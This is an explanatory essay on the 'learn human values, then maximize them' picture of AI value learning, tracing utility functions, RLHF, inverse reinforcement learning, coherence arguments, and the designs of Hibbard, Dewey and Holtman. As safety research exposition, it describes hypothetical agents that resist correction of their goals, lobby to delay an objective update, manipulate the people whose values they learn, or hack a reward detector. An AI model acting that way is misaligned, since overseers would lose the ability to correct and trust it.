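# Learning human values first and maximizing them afterwards: the two-stage picture of value learning

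## Utility functions, reward models and the two-stage picture of value learning

Value learning is the attempt in AI safety research to build systems that learn what people value and act on it, rather than pursue a goal written by a programmer. Researchers study it because people struggle to state what they want precisely enough for a machine to pursue it, and a capable machine that pursues a slightly wrong goal can do real damage. In the 2010s, researchers often pictured a system that would first learn human values and then maximize what it had learned. This is called the two-stage picture, or learn-then-maximize.

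The systems that companies later trained, including the language models behind chatbots, also learn from human judgments, but they combine learning and maximizing differently from the two-stage picture. Explaining the difference requires a few concepts from decision theory and machine learning. A household robot that tidies a living room can illustrate them.

### Utility and the hand-written objective

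A utility function assigns every possible outcome a number, higher for better. It can also score whole histories, so that how a room became tidy counts as well as the result. Suppose the family who own the robot would give 10 to a tidy room, 0 to the room as it is now, and −40 to a tidy room with a broken vase.

The robot can't be sure which outcome its actions will bring about, so it needs a way to compare gambles. It can compare their expected utilities, which are found by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the theory's slogan as "choose the act with the highest expected utility." Suppose the robot has two routes across the room. On the fast route, it always completes the job but knocks over the vase one time in ten. On the slow route, it never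 touches the vase, but one time in five its battery dies before it has achieved anything.

| Route | Expected utility, family's numbers | Expected utility, tidiness only |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−40) = 5 | 10 |
| Slow | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |

The slow route scores higher with the family's numbers. In the right-hand column, a programmer who is thinking only about tidiness supplies the numbers instead, giving 10 to a tidy room and 0 to an untidy one. This is a hand-written objective, a utility or reward function that designers specify themselves. The robot now takes the fast route and breaks the vase on one run in ten, even though its software has no faults and its arithmetic is correct.

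The vase example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), in which a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment gives everything else a weight of zero, so the robot will sacrifice any amount of it for a small gain on the task. The programmer can add a penalty for broken vases, but a room contains many other things the objective omits (the paper mentions electrical sockets and the walls), and Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could identify and penalize every possible disruption.

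Incomplete objectives do not always cause trouble. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. An objective that counts only the attic and the bedroom never ranks a worse result above a better one, although it scores some unequal results as equal. An objective that counts only the attic does rank a worse result higher, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, while their values to the owner are 1 and 2. In this small example, leaving things out is roughly safe as long as everything omitted matters no more in total than any single thing included. That condition is unlikely to hold in a living room full of breakable objects, wiring and pets.

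### Reward, policy and reward model

So far the robot has picked between two routes that somebody described to it in advance. Real robots have to make long sequences of small movements, and the usual way to train them is reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a numerical signal. A reward function provides the signal by scoring individual steps, for example +1 each time a toy goes into the toy box. Training adjusts the policy, the rule by which the robot chooses its actions given what its sensors show. In current systems the policy is often a neural network.

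Training aims at the policy with the highest expected total reward. In symbols, the value of a policy π is

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E stands for the average over everything that might happen, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the process with a thermostat that earns +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of its target. At first it switches the heater on and off at random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many episodes it comes to switch the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, because those choices brought more reward. A tidying robot would begin just as badly, by pushing toys around.

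Reward functions and utility functions both rank behaviour, and either can serve as the objective in what follows. It matters more whether the function is part of the running system. A robot that plans by looking up the utility of each option needs the function every time it makes a choice. The function is then an explicit objective, meaning a distinct part of the system that the rest of the system maximizes. A robot trained by reinforcement learning can run without its reward function after training, because the rewards have already shaped its policy.

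Writing a reward function for "tidy" is hard, as the vase showed, but people can usually recognize a tidy room when they see one. Designers can use this ability to build a reward model. They show people recordings of two attempts at the job, ask which is better, collect many such answers, and fit a second neural network to predict them. That network's score then replaces the hand-written reward. Lambert notes that in standard reinforcement learning, the reward is a part of the environment that the designer cannot alter. A reward model gives the designer considerable control over the result but makes the system more complicated.

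Training a policy this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and its best-known use is on language models. In that case, the policy is the language model, and an action is normally a whole answer to a user's prompt. Lambert describes three basic steps: training a language model that can follow instructions, collecting human preferences and fitting a reward model to them, and optimizing the language model against the reward model's scores.

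The reward model is only an approximation of what people want, and a policy that chases its scores too hard can drift into strange behaviour that scores well. RLHF therefore usually subtracts a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The policy maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the policy as it stood before this training began and β sets how much each unit of drift costs. For the robot, a large β would mean staying close to the way it already tidied, and a small β would give it more freedom to hunt for reward.

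### Infer the objective, then maximize it

With these concepts in hand, the two-stage picture is easy to state.

1. Infer the objective. The robot, or a separate program, studies evidence about what the household values, such as how the family tidy up and what they say about the result. The output is a utility function or a reward function.
2. Maximize the objective. A planner or a reinforcement learning algorithm takes that function as given and looks for the behaviour that scores highest on it.

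The function passes from the first step to the second once the inference has finished, and it no longer changes after that. Any error about the vase therefore remains while the second step searches for high scores. The function is also an explicit objective in the sense above, a condition that Rohin Shah spelled out in *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) for both learned and hand-designed functions.

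Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) was the obvious tool for the first step. It starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for good behaviour. If the parents always move the vase to a high shelf before they vacuum, IRL should return a function that gives a broken vase a very low reward.

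The wording of the time largely supports the view that people did think of value learning as two steps, rather than critics tidying up a messier set of ideas afterwards. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes the value learning problem in its introduction as that of building AI systems that can "first learn human values and then to act in accordance to them". "First" and "then" might mark only a logical order, since nobody can act on values they have no knowledge of, but the design Sotala sketches follows the same order. The system finds out what a person experiences as rewarding, builds a map of that person's concepts and the feelings attached to them, and then uses the map to rank outcomes.

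In the same 2016 paper, Sotala is sceptical about passing a utility function from one step to the other. Sotala argues that a utility function treats preferences as a black box, so it handles inner conflict badly, as with an addict who wants a drug but also wants not to want it. It also doesn't explain how values change. One danger the paper lists concerns this handover between steps. In "value lock-in", an AI learns one set of values and keeps enforcing it after people's values have changed.

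Garriga Alonso (2019) later described this approach more bluntly in *Ambitious Value Learning*, an announcement for a reading-group session at the University of Cambridge, calling it the "traditional" one in AI safety. Researchers would learn "(or write down)" everything that people value, then give the result to an AI to maximize. In this description, learning and writing are interchangeable, because the AI would do the same thing with the values either way. The word "traditional" calls for some caution, though, because the session was about a series of posts by Shah and others that challenged this framing, and people who are about to criticize a view have reason to state it in its simplest form.

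That simplification appears in a post by Paul Christiano that the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, republished in 2018. The post describes a system that observes what its user says and does, infers the user's preferences, and tries to improve the world by those preferences, "perhaps while working alongside the user and asking clarifying questions". A system that keeps asking questions has not finished learning when it starts to act. In a note at the head of the republished post, Shah acknowledges this broader version, but tells readers that it is fine to imagine inferring a utility function from data and optimizing it. This is the two-stage picture, without the clarifying questions.

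The short form of the two-stage picture remained in use. Filan (2020), introducing an interview with Shah on the AI safety podcast AXRP, described one approach to useful AI in which a system watches humans do a task, infers what they are trying to do, and then tries to do that well. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a critique of the field's reliance on preferences, still disputed the assumption that a reward or utility function models human preferences well and that a system can then optimize that function.

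### The naive plan

In its crudest form, the two-stage picture was a plan for aligning powerful AI. Developers would first collect a huge record of human behaviour, perhaps from the internet, and run inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) on it to recover a reward function that represents human values. They would then use reinforcement learning to train an AI that maximizes that function.

The two-stage picture was a more reasonable guess in the mid-2010s than it looks now. The most impressive AI systems of those years were reinforcement learners such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and they could not predict what people would prefer. Knowledge of human values would have to come from outside the optimizer, and a separately inferred reward function was a natural way to supply it. Some academics went further and assumed that the second step could use any AI capable of maximizing an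 arbitrary reward function, even one that did not use machine learning.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a 2017 University of Cambridge seminar notice about an early RLHF paper, warned that getting hand-written goal functions slightly wrong could lead to dangerous behaviour, and gave this as the reason for doing without them. The experiments taught only physical skills and video games, but the notice added that one could imagine the method applying to moral values too.

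Researchers knew at the time that the plan was naive. Christiano thought goal inference was a particularly promising angle on AI safety, but he also thought it rested on the optimistic assumption that one can model a person as an imperfect rational agent and extract the values that agent is imperfectly pursuing. To isolate the difficulty, he imagined a system with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations, which had only to find a reasonable approximation to what that human wants. He judged that even this easier problem "remains wide open". The naive plan is therefore better read as a simplified model for finding problems than as something people expected to carry out. Some of those problems did turn up later in work on language models.

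Two questions about the picture remain. The first is how much of it came from the hand-written design. The tidying robot had an optimizer, and a single function for it to maximize, before anyone proposed that the robot should learn anything. If value learning only replaced that function with a learned one, it may have kept more of the hand-written design than its proponents intended. The second question is how far later training departed from the picture. An RLHF reward model closely resembles the output of the first stage, and training a policy against it resembles the second. Whether the resemblance is more than superficial depends on when the human feedback arrives and on whether the trained policy contains anything that corresponds to the learned objective.

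## What the learned objective took over from the hand-written one

The tidying robot had three parts before anyone proposed that it should learn what the family value: a model of the world, a utility function u, and a rule that picks the action with the highest expected utility. In symbols, the rule is

a* = argmaxₐ Σₒ P(o | a) × u(o).

Here P(o | a) is the world model's probability for outcome o after action a, the sum is over all possible outcomes, and argmax means "the action that makes this sum largest".

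The choice rule works the same way wherever u comes from. Suppose the programmers run IRL on a month of the family's behavior and get an estimate, û, that assigns a broken vase −38 instead of the family's −40 and matches their values for everything else. Two-stage value learning replaces the programmers' tidiness-only u with û and leaves the world model and the choice rule unchanged. The robot now prefers the slow route, by 8 to 5.2.

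Shah's explicit-objective model allows a learned objective to replace a hand-written one, since it covers both. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah chose to "simply assume it by fiat" rather than defend the model. One reader commented that people had tried to write down what they want, had failed, and now proposed to write it down using data, which "seems like it will have all the same problems". The reader also gave the natural defence that values are too complex to write out, while an instruction to learn them from human behaviour is short. But somebody still has to specify what counts as a human and how behaviour relates to values, and can get either wrong. Shah replied that the next posts in the series would make almost exactly these points.

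### Why only the objective seemed open to design

Shah's post mentions that others usually justified the model by citing a theorem about rational preferences, by pointing to an idealized agent called AIXI, and by treating the model as the natural idealization of reinforcement learning. Shah did not argue for the model.

The argument from rational preferences starts with the fact that inconsistent preferences can be exploited. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, gave a simple example of such preferences in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel. Other agents can profit from such inconsistencies, so a machine able to inspect and rewrite itself would have reason to remove them before others exploited them. Omohundro used von Neumann and Morgenstern's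 expected utility theorem to describe the machine that would result. Under this theorem, an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function.

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed, seemed to settle the remaining parts. It is a mathematical definition of an agent with unlimited computing power. The agent considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives simpler hypotheses more weight, updates the weights as observations arrive, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No real machine can run AIXI, but as an ideal it specifies how to predict and how to choose, and leaves only the reward open.

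Together, these ideas implied that a machine far more intelligent than people would look to them like an expected utility maximizer, because they could not exploit it. Mathematics would determine everything about the machine except its utility function, so designers could make it safe only through that function. Small errors in the function could be disastrous, and human values are complicated, so learning the function looked better than writing it by hand. On this reasoning, the nature of intelligence forced designers to use an explicit objective. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky claimed there were "excellent reasons beyond academic habit and mathematical convenience" for thinking about advanced AI in terms of expected utility.

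### How much the theorems prove

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) reviewed the results people cite to show that an agent that is hard to exploit must maximize expected utility, and found that none of them establishes this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for instance, is about agents whose preferences satisfy four axioms, and does not involve exploitation. One of these axioms, completeness, requires that given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

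Thornley's example of incomplete preferences is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may prefer neither, and still prefer neither after a dollar is added to the egg. An indifferent person would then prefer the egg with the dollar, so this person has a gap in their preferences. They could trade the egg and the dollar for the album, then trade the album for the egg alone, and finish a dollar poorer. They can prevent this loss by never choosing something worse than an option they already turned down. If an agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades on offer, this policy never requires it to act against its preferences. Such an agent avoids this kind of exploitation, even though no utility function represents its preferences.

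Shah raised a different objection at the end of the series that had presented the explicit-objective model. If a utility function may score whole histories, any behaviour maximizes some utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows how to construct one for any policy π, by giving the highest score when the latest action is the one π would take and zero otherwise. By this measure, a robot that spins on the spot all day is a perfect maximizer. The theorem therefore rules out no observable behaviour, and it can't show that a superintelligent machine would pursue goals in the dangerous sense. Shah gave the example that somebody who models a pocket calculator as maximizing correct answers should expect it to answer 8 to "5 + 3" even after it has been hit with a hammer.

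Shah accepted that people may well build goal-directed AI because it is useful, and that a system that really does maximize a simple function internally would raise all the old concerns. But if engineering choices rather than mathematics make AI goal-directed, designers can choose differently and can influence more than the utility function. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagreed in part, arguing that the pressure towards coherence still pushes systems towards goal-directedness. Such a pressure may matter a great deal in practice, but saying that it exists is a much weaker claim than the one that implied u was the only thing left to design.

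Even a sound coherence theorem would concern only what an agent does, so it couldn't show that the agent has an explicit objective. A commenter on the online essay *What are we assuming about utility functions?* pointed out that an agent can act as if it first infers probabilities and then maximizes expected value without having separate modules for the two jobs. The commenter's example was the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements. Omohundro gave a separate argument for an explicit objective.

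### Goal preservation and the finished objective

In the talk *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) predicted that self-improving systems would clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. He argued that the first version of a system might have goals that are only implicit in its code. Once it can foresee that later versions will modify themselves, it has a reason to make those goals explicit, so that a later change doesn't alter them by accident. It also has a reason to protect them. A robot that wants a tidy room should expect less tidiness from a successor that wants something else, so changing its goal is nearly always a mistake by its present standards.

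Omohundro allowed three exceptions. The first is a contrived utility function that refers to its own value. The second is a utility function so large that deleting unused parts saves valuable storage. In the third, which Omohundro credited to Carl Shulman, an agent adds a preference for retaliation to its utility function and reveals the change to deter attackers.

The Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a self-improving program, gives goal preservation a precise form. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, and even remove the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved that the change is useful according to its utility function. The initial utility function therefore governs everything the machine later becomes. The user can choose any initial utility function, according to Schmidhuber's later survey, *2006* (2007).

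If the machine will resist changes to whatever objective function it has when it starts to act, people won't be able to correct the function later, so it has to be right beforehand. When the function is learned, the machine therefore has to finish learning it before acting.

Everitt and colleagues tested the premise formally by letting an agent change its own utility function at any step. They compared three ways the agent might evaluate the future.

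- A "hedonistic" agent scores future events with whatever utility function it will have by then. Its best move is to install a function that always returns 1. In the paper's example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it do this and no longer needs to win.
- An "ignorant" agent scores the future with its current function but overlooks how a modification would change its later actions. It is indifferent between modifying itself and not doing so, and may damage itself by accident.
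- A "realistic" agent foresees the effect of a modification and judges it by its current function. The chess player would see that a successor content with any result would play worse chess, and would leave the function alone.

Only the realistic agent behaves as Omohundro predicted. Goal preservation therefore depends on the agent's design, and Omohundro's argument applies only to agents that anticipate their own modification.

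Everitt and colleagues note that the result also has a downside, since a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct a mistaken utility function. If learning works by changing the utility function over time, the agent will also want to modify itself to stop learning. This seems to strongly support finishing value learning before the agent starts maximizing.

But it depends on how the learning works. The robot could have a fixed goal of doing what the family want, while being uncertain what that is. Evidence about the vase would then change its beliefs but not its goal, just as evidence about the weather would. The robot would have no reason to stop learning, because better information would help it achieve that goal. The goal must refer to the family's wishes in the right way from the start, and the robot must interpret evidence about those wishes correctly. That is demanding,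 but it doesn't require the robot to know all the family's values before it moves any toys.

### Four assumptions that came with the substitution

A programmer writing an objective by hand has to write something down, and a single explicit function is convenient, so it was natural to assume one. Learning the function adds the assumption that people's values fit into one. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* separates this claim about humans from the claim that advanced machines will behave like utility maximizers, and identifies economics as the main support for the claim about humans. One commenter thought that economists had adopted utility largely because it made the mathematics tractable. In the discussion under the ambitious value learning post, Shah defended the assumption by arguing that one could rank every possible sequence of actions, take the best, and find a function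 for which it is optimal. Another participant replied that the ranking would consist largely of difficult judgment calls, with no agreed standard for what counts as a mistake. Such a function may therefore exist in principle without giving an inference algorithm a definite target.

A hand-written function is also complete before use, since the choice rule cannot run without it. A learned function need not be, because a rough estimate can drive behaviour too. One of the practical problems Shah listed was acting on the function before it has converged. The ambitious version set these problems aside by assuming unlimited data and computing power. At least in Shah's model, the learned function was complete because of this assumption, and nobody had shown that a real system could learn a complete one.

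The hand-written objective was separate from the optimizer because programmers knew about vases and typed in the scores, while the robot knew about routes and batteries. Once the robot learns what people want, that is knowledge about the world, much like knowing where they keep the toys. Designers can still store it as a separate scoring function, which is easier to inspect or replace, but they now need to justify that choice.

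Finally, people were involved only at the start. In the two-stage picture, the family's job ends once the data are collected, just as a programmer's ends once the code is written. Shah came to see this as a central weakness. A system meant to produce good outcomes over a long period needs continuing information about people to stay on course, because no fixed set of observations settles what they would want in circumstances nobody has met yet. Ambitious value learning did not clearly provide this.

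### Inheritance or common practice

All four assumptions fit the hand-written utility maximizer, but they also fit most of twentieth-century engineering, so they may simply come from that wider tradition. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell calls the usual approach to AI the "standard model", in which people define an objective for the machine and the machine does the rest. Control theorists minimize cost functions, operations researchers maximize rewards, statisticians minimize expected loss, and economists maximize individual utility, social welfare or profit. Russell traces the idea to Aristotle's remark that we deliberate about means and take the end as given.

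IRL belongs to this wider tradition. Russell proposed it in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in 2000. Control engineers had long studied the similar problem of finding the cost function that a given controller minimizes, and economists had long estimated utilities from people's choices. Both fields separated inference from optimization without a theory of superintelligence. Much IRL research aimed only to imitate a demonstrator, and for that purpose it is convenient to collect the demonstrations first and run the robot afterwards.

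Russell also points out that in the 1980s AI researchers stopped assuming that a machine could know for certain the state of the world or the effects of its actions, but mostly went on treating its objective as certain. They did so even in applications such as recommending medical treatment, where a system cannot know in advance what patients, relatives and insurers prefer. Russell finds this oversight puzzling. It is hard to blame on the theory of self-improving agents, since researchers who worried about runaway AI were then a very small part of the field, and it suggests a habit across the whole field.

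Value learning may share a feature with hand-written agents because it inherited the feature or because the feature was common practice. The reasons researchers gave at the time would be better evidence of which explanation is right than the shared feature itself. If value learning inherited the finished objective, we would expect researchers to justify it by appeal to coherence or goal preservation, and to keep it even where it is inconvenient. If it was just common practice, we would expect them to give no reason or mention tractability, and to drop it as soon as better methods appear. Shah's list of usual justifications includes both kinds, because coherence and AIXI come from the theory of ideal agents, while the idealization of reinforcement learning comes from ordinary machine learning.

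This evidence suggests that the explicit function and its separation from the optimizer were mostly common practice, for which safety theorists later supplied deeper reasons. The case for inheritance is stronger for finishing the objective before use, because goal preservation gave safety researchers a reason to do so that an engineer tuning a controller did not have. The evidence is mixed even there, since Everitt and colleagues describe Daniel Dewey's 2011 proposal, an early value-learning design, as one in which the agent learns its utility function during interaction. The two explanations also overlap, because the hand-written utility maximizer was an instance of the standard model.

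In Russell's alternative, the machine starts out uncertain about human preferences and keeps receiving evidence about them while it runs, as in an assistance game, but it still has the single aim of satisfying those preferences. Rohin Shah, summarizing Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), agreed with moving away from fixed objectives but objected that the book gives the impression that safety requires only optimizing the right objective, at least with one person and one robot. Shah expected further problems if powerful systems come from learning alone, including that a trained system might not pursue the objective used to train it.

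### Written or learned, closed or revisable

Where an objective comes from and whether people can still revise it are separate questions, though discussions of the two-stage picture often conflate them. An objective may come from a programmer or from data, and in either case it may be fixed once the agent starts to act or remain open to revision.

| | Closed when the agent starts to act | Revisable while the agent acts |
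|---|---|---|
| Written by people | The tidiness-only robot | Holtman's updatable reward function |
| Learned from people | IRL followed by maximization | Assistance games |

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) belongs in the top right-hand cell. It describes an agent whose designers expect their first attempt at a utility function to have loopholes. The agent has two reward functions. People write a "payload" function that describes what they currently want, and authorized users can upload a new version through an input terminal at any time. A fixed "container" function makes the agent follow whichever payload is current. An agent that protects its own goals will protect the container, which leaves people free to replace the payload.

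The container alone is not enough, because the agent may try to influence the uploads. Holtman's example is an agent that runs a car factory. At first a petrol car scores 2 and an electric car 1. After the agent's sixth action, people who have become worried about global warming upload a function that scores a petrol car at −2. In each step, the agent can make ten cars, or make nine petrol cars and use the remaining resources to lobby for a delay to the upload. Lobbying for a step means making one fewer petrol car, which loses 2 points. Delaying the upload by a full step gains 10 points, because ten petrol cars score 20 under the old function and ten electric cars score 10 under the new one. In simulations, an agent with only the simple container lobbied, and with enough lobbying power it prevented the upload altogether.

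Holtman's remedy is a balancing term. When the payload changes, the container adds the value the agent could have expected under the old payload and subtracts the value it can expect under the new one. In a three-step run without discounting, the agent earns 20 + 20 + 20 = 60 if there is no upload. With an upload after the first step, it earns 20 + 10 + 10 = 40, and the balancing term adds 40 − 20 = 20, for a total of 60 again. The agent gains nothing by delaying the upload, and in this simulation it did not lobby at any level of lobbying power.

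The drawback is that the agent plans as though the current payload will last forever, even when it can predict the change. When Holtman let it build extra petrol-car equipment just before the upload, it stopped production to build machinery that it never used. The protection was also incomplete, because in a second simulation the agent still had a reason to lobby at some intermediate levels of lobbying power. In that simulation, people who saw petrol cars still being made after an upload would assume a fault and disable the petrol equipment by force. The balancing term takes into account an imagined future in which the agent ignores the upload and suffers this attack, and this gave the agent its reason to lobby.

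These are toy worlds, and Holtman lists other ways such an agent could fail, such as dismantling the terminal for spare parts or building other agents that have no terminal. Still, the toy worlds are enough to show that a hand-written objective need not be final. Holtman contrasts the design with agents that learn from human feedback, where the function that people gradually improve lies inside the learning system's own data structures. Holtman suggests that the terminal could serve as an independent off switch for such a learner.

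## Which early proposals learned first and acted afterwards

Sotala's 2016 definition of value learning, in which a system "first" learns human values and "then" acts on them, fits few of the early designs. Sotala cites the safety researchers Daniel Dewey and Nate Soares, but neither described a system that waits to act until it has finished learning. Among the best-known proposals from 2001 to 2015, only Bill Hibbard's clearly have a learner that finishes before a maximizer starts. Hibbard later wrote that his maximizer also keeps learning.

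A proposal can keep one part of the two-stage picture and drop another, so it helps to ask the same questions of each: when the learning stops, who acts until then, what the designers still write by hand, and whether anyone can revise the objective later.

### Hibbard's two agents

Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made a first attempt at two-stage value learning in 2001. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) describes his plan: train a simple system to recognize positive emotions in people's faces, voices and body language, then build an intelligent system that acts to produce many such emotions. A powerful optimizer could satisfy the recognizer with vast numbers of easily made mechanical figures that look happy, and Hibbard later acknowledged this flaw.

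*Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (Hibbard, 2012) also put learning before acting, but required much more of the learner. Hibbard believed that people can't write down their own values accurately, and compared this to machine translation, where programs that learned from large samples of real language had outperformed rules written by expert linguists. But learning values this way would take a powerful AI, and a powerful AI is only safe if it already knows human values. Hibbard called this a chicken-and-egg problem and split the agent in two to solve it.

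A complete agent in Hibbard's framework has the same three parts as the tidying robot: a world model, a utility function and a choice rule. The first agent, π₆, has only the part that learns the world model. It looks for the program that best explains a recorded history h₀ of actions and observations:

λ(h₀) = argmax over q of P(h₀ | q) × 4^(−|q|).

Here q is a candidate program, P(h₀ | q) is the probability that q would produce the recorded observations, and |q| is the program's length in bits. Every extra bit divides the score by four, so a longer program has to fit the history much better to score higher. Hibbard gives the example of a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. It produces the sequence 1, 0, 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. If this program is 5 bits long, it scores about 0.000125. A 10-bit program that outputs exactly that sequence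 every time scores about 0.000001. The search always ends, because a program that lists the whole history fits it perfectly, and any longer program must score lower.

People are part of the world, so an accurate enough model will include what each of them values. To learn this, π₆ needs to observe how people respond to an AI's actions, but Hibbard doesn't want π₆ itself to act. Instead, he has many "surrogate" agents interact with people. These are safe AIs of human-level ability, independent of π₆ and of each other, and they communicate with every human through speech and visually. π₆ observes for a period set by its designers and then reports its best model. In the household, a modest helper robot might spend a month tidying and chatting with the family while a separate computer records everything and builds a model of the home and the people in it.

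The second agent, πₘ, then acts in the world without surrogates. It computes its utility function from the model that π₆ reported. To score a possible future, it shows the modelled version of each person an interactive simulation of that future and asks for a rating between 0 and 1. It puts each rating through a curve f that rises more and more slowly, and averages the results over all n people:

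u(future) = (1/n) × Σᵢ f(rating by person i).

Hibbard does not specify the exact curve. If it is f(x) = (3x − x²)/2, for example, raising someone's rating from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.135 to that person's term, compared with 0.065 for raising someone else's from 0.8 to 0.9. The agent therefore gains about twice as much by helping the less satisfied person.

This is very close to the two-stage picture. The main difference is that π₆ provides a model of the world, including its people, and the utility function appears only once πₘ starts questioning the modelled people.

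### Why Hibbard kept the learner from acting

Hibbard proved that π₆ will report its model accurately and do nothing else. π₆ has no explicit utility function, but it works as though it were maximizing the score in the formula above, and its only action is to report the highest-scoring program. The score depends on the program and the recorded history. The history is complete before π₆ computes anything, so no report can change it, and π₆ can get a high score only by finding the best program. π₆ also makes no predictions, so it can't plan around what people will do with its report. A learner that acted and was scored on predicting what happened next could raise its score by making the family more predictable, for instance by locking them in the living room.

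The proof is sound, but it covers only the safest part of the system. It doesn't cover the surrogates, and anyone who could build reliably safe AIs of human-level ability would already have solved much of the original problem. It also treats π₆ as a pure calculation, whereas a real computer needs memory and power to search through programs. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) treats the value of extra computing resources to real-world systems as a separate problem.

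πₘ does act, and one of Hibbard's main precautions is to fix people's values at the moment it starts. In a simpler version of the design, each modelled person rates a future as they would by the time it arrives. Suppose the parents rate a tidy room at 0.9 and a tidy room with a broken vase at 0.1. If the agent can persuade them over the coming months that vases don't matter, their future selves will rate both rooms at 0.9, and it can take the fast route without losing anything. It therefore has a reason to work on the parents' opinions. Hibbard removed that reason by having the earlier version of each person do the rating. The parents as they were on the first day still give the broken vase 0.1, whatever the agent has talked them into since. The designers also list the people whose ratings count at the start, so the agent can't raise its score by creating new people who are easier to please.

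Hibbard closed the objective to stop the agent from changing the people it was supposed to serve, not to preserve the agent's goals. His proposal fits the two-stage picture best, and its finished objective was a deliberate safety measure, not just a leftover from hand-written designs.

Hibbard acknowledged that he couldn't prove πₘ free of all unintended behaviour, but he argued that every sane person gives human extinction almost the lowest possible value, so πₘ's utility function will do the same. He had already debated this claim with Luke Muehlhauser in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012). Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a research group on AI risk, replied that most people think some fates are worse than death, and that many futures short of extinction would also be terrible.

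### Whether the second agent keeps learning

A fixed record of everybody's values becomes outdated as people change and new people are born. In the 2012 paper, πₘ keeps updating its world model, perhaps at every time step, and Hibbard asked whether it should also update the list of people and their values. Those already on the list could decide by consensus who else counts as human. He wrote that πₘ should redefine its utility function periodically to keep up with humanity, but added that letting the function evolve could bring risks. Proofs that agents protect their goals don't settle the matter, because they concern changes that an agent chooses to make. These updates would be part of πₘ's definition, so it would carry them out whether or not its current function favoured them.

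Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, compared his 2012 paper with Russell's book and wrote that the agent relearns people's values periodically, "perhaps at each time step". The 2012 text is less definite, and Hibbard had some reason to stress the resemblance, because he saw Russell's agreement as vindication for a largely forgotten paper. He also criticized the paper for not referring to research on inverse reinforcement learning. If we accept the 2019 reading, the first stage is a start-up phase that lasts until the system knows enough to act, and after that the system keeps learning while it acts.

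### Dewey's pool of utility functions

A year before Hibbard's paper, Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, had described an agent with no handover at all. Dewey's complaint was that reinforcement learners maximize expected reward, which isn't what people want from them. His value learner has a pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each, which depends on everything the agent has done and observed. In slightly simplified notation, it chooses

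a* = argmaxₐ Σₕ P(h | a) × Σ_U P(U | h) × U(h).

Here h is a complete possible history, including what has already happened and everything that would follow action a. P(h | a) is the world model's probability for that history, and P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right utility function, given that history. The only real change from the tidying robot's original rule is that a weighted average of utility functions replaces the single u.

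Suppose the robot's pool has two functions. The "tidiness" function gives 10 to any tidy room and 0 to an untidy one. The "careful" function uses the family's numbers, so it also gives −40 to a tidy room with a broken vase. Suppose too that the robot starts with a probability of 0.3 for the careful function, and that a tidying run by itself reveals nothing about which function is right. A tidy room with a broken vase has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−40) = −5. The fast route scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) = 8.5 and the slow route scores 8, so the robot takes the fast one.

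Later, the robot sees a parent lift the vase onto a high shelf before vacuuming and put it back afterwards. Its designers have specified that a parent would do this with probability 0.8 if the careful function is right and 0.2 if the tidiness function is. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the careful function rises to

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63.

The fast route now scores about 6.8, while the slow route still scores 8. The robot therefore changes routes while it is already in use, without needing a new objective.

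The formula can also make the robot look for evidence, because it weights each function by the probability that function would have at the end of a possible future. Suppose the robot can ask the family which function is right, and they will answer truthfully, but the delay lowers its score by 0.5 points. The robot still gives a probability of 0.3 to the answer that it should take the slow route, for 8 points, and 0.7 to the answer that it can take the fast route, for 10. Its expected score is 9.4, or 8.9 after the delay, compared with 8.5 if it doesn't ask. An agent that already has some values while it learns others may also try to manipulate the learning. Armstrong (2015) set out to remove this danger in *Motivated Value Selection*.

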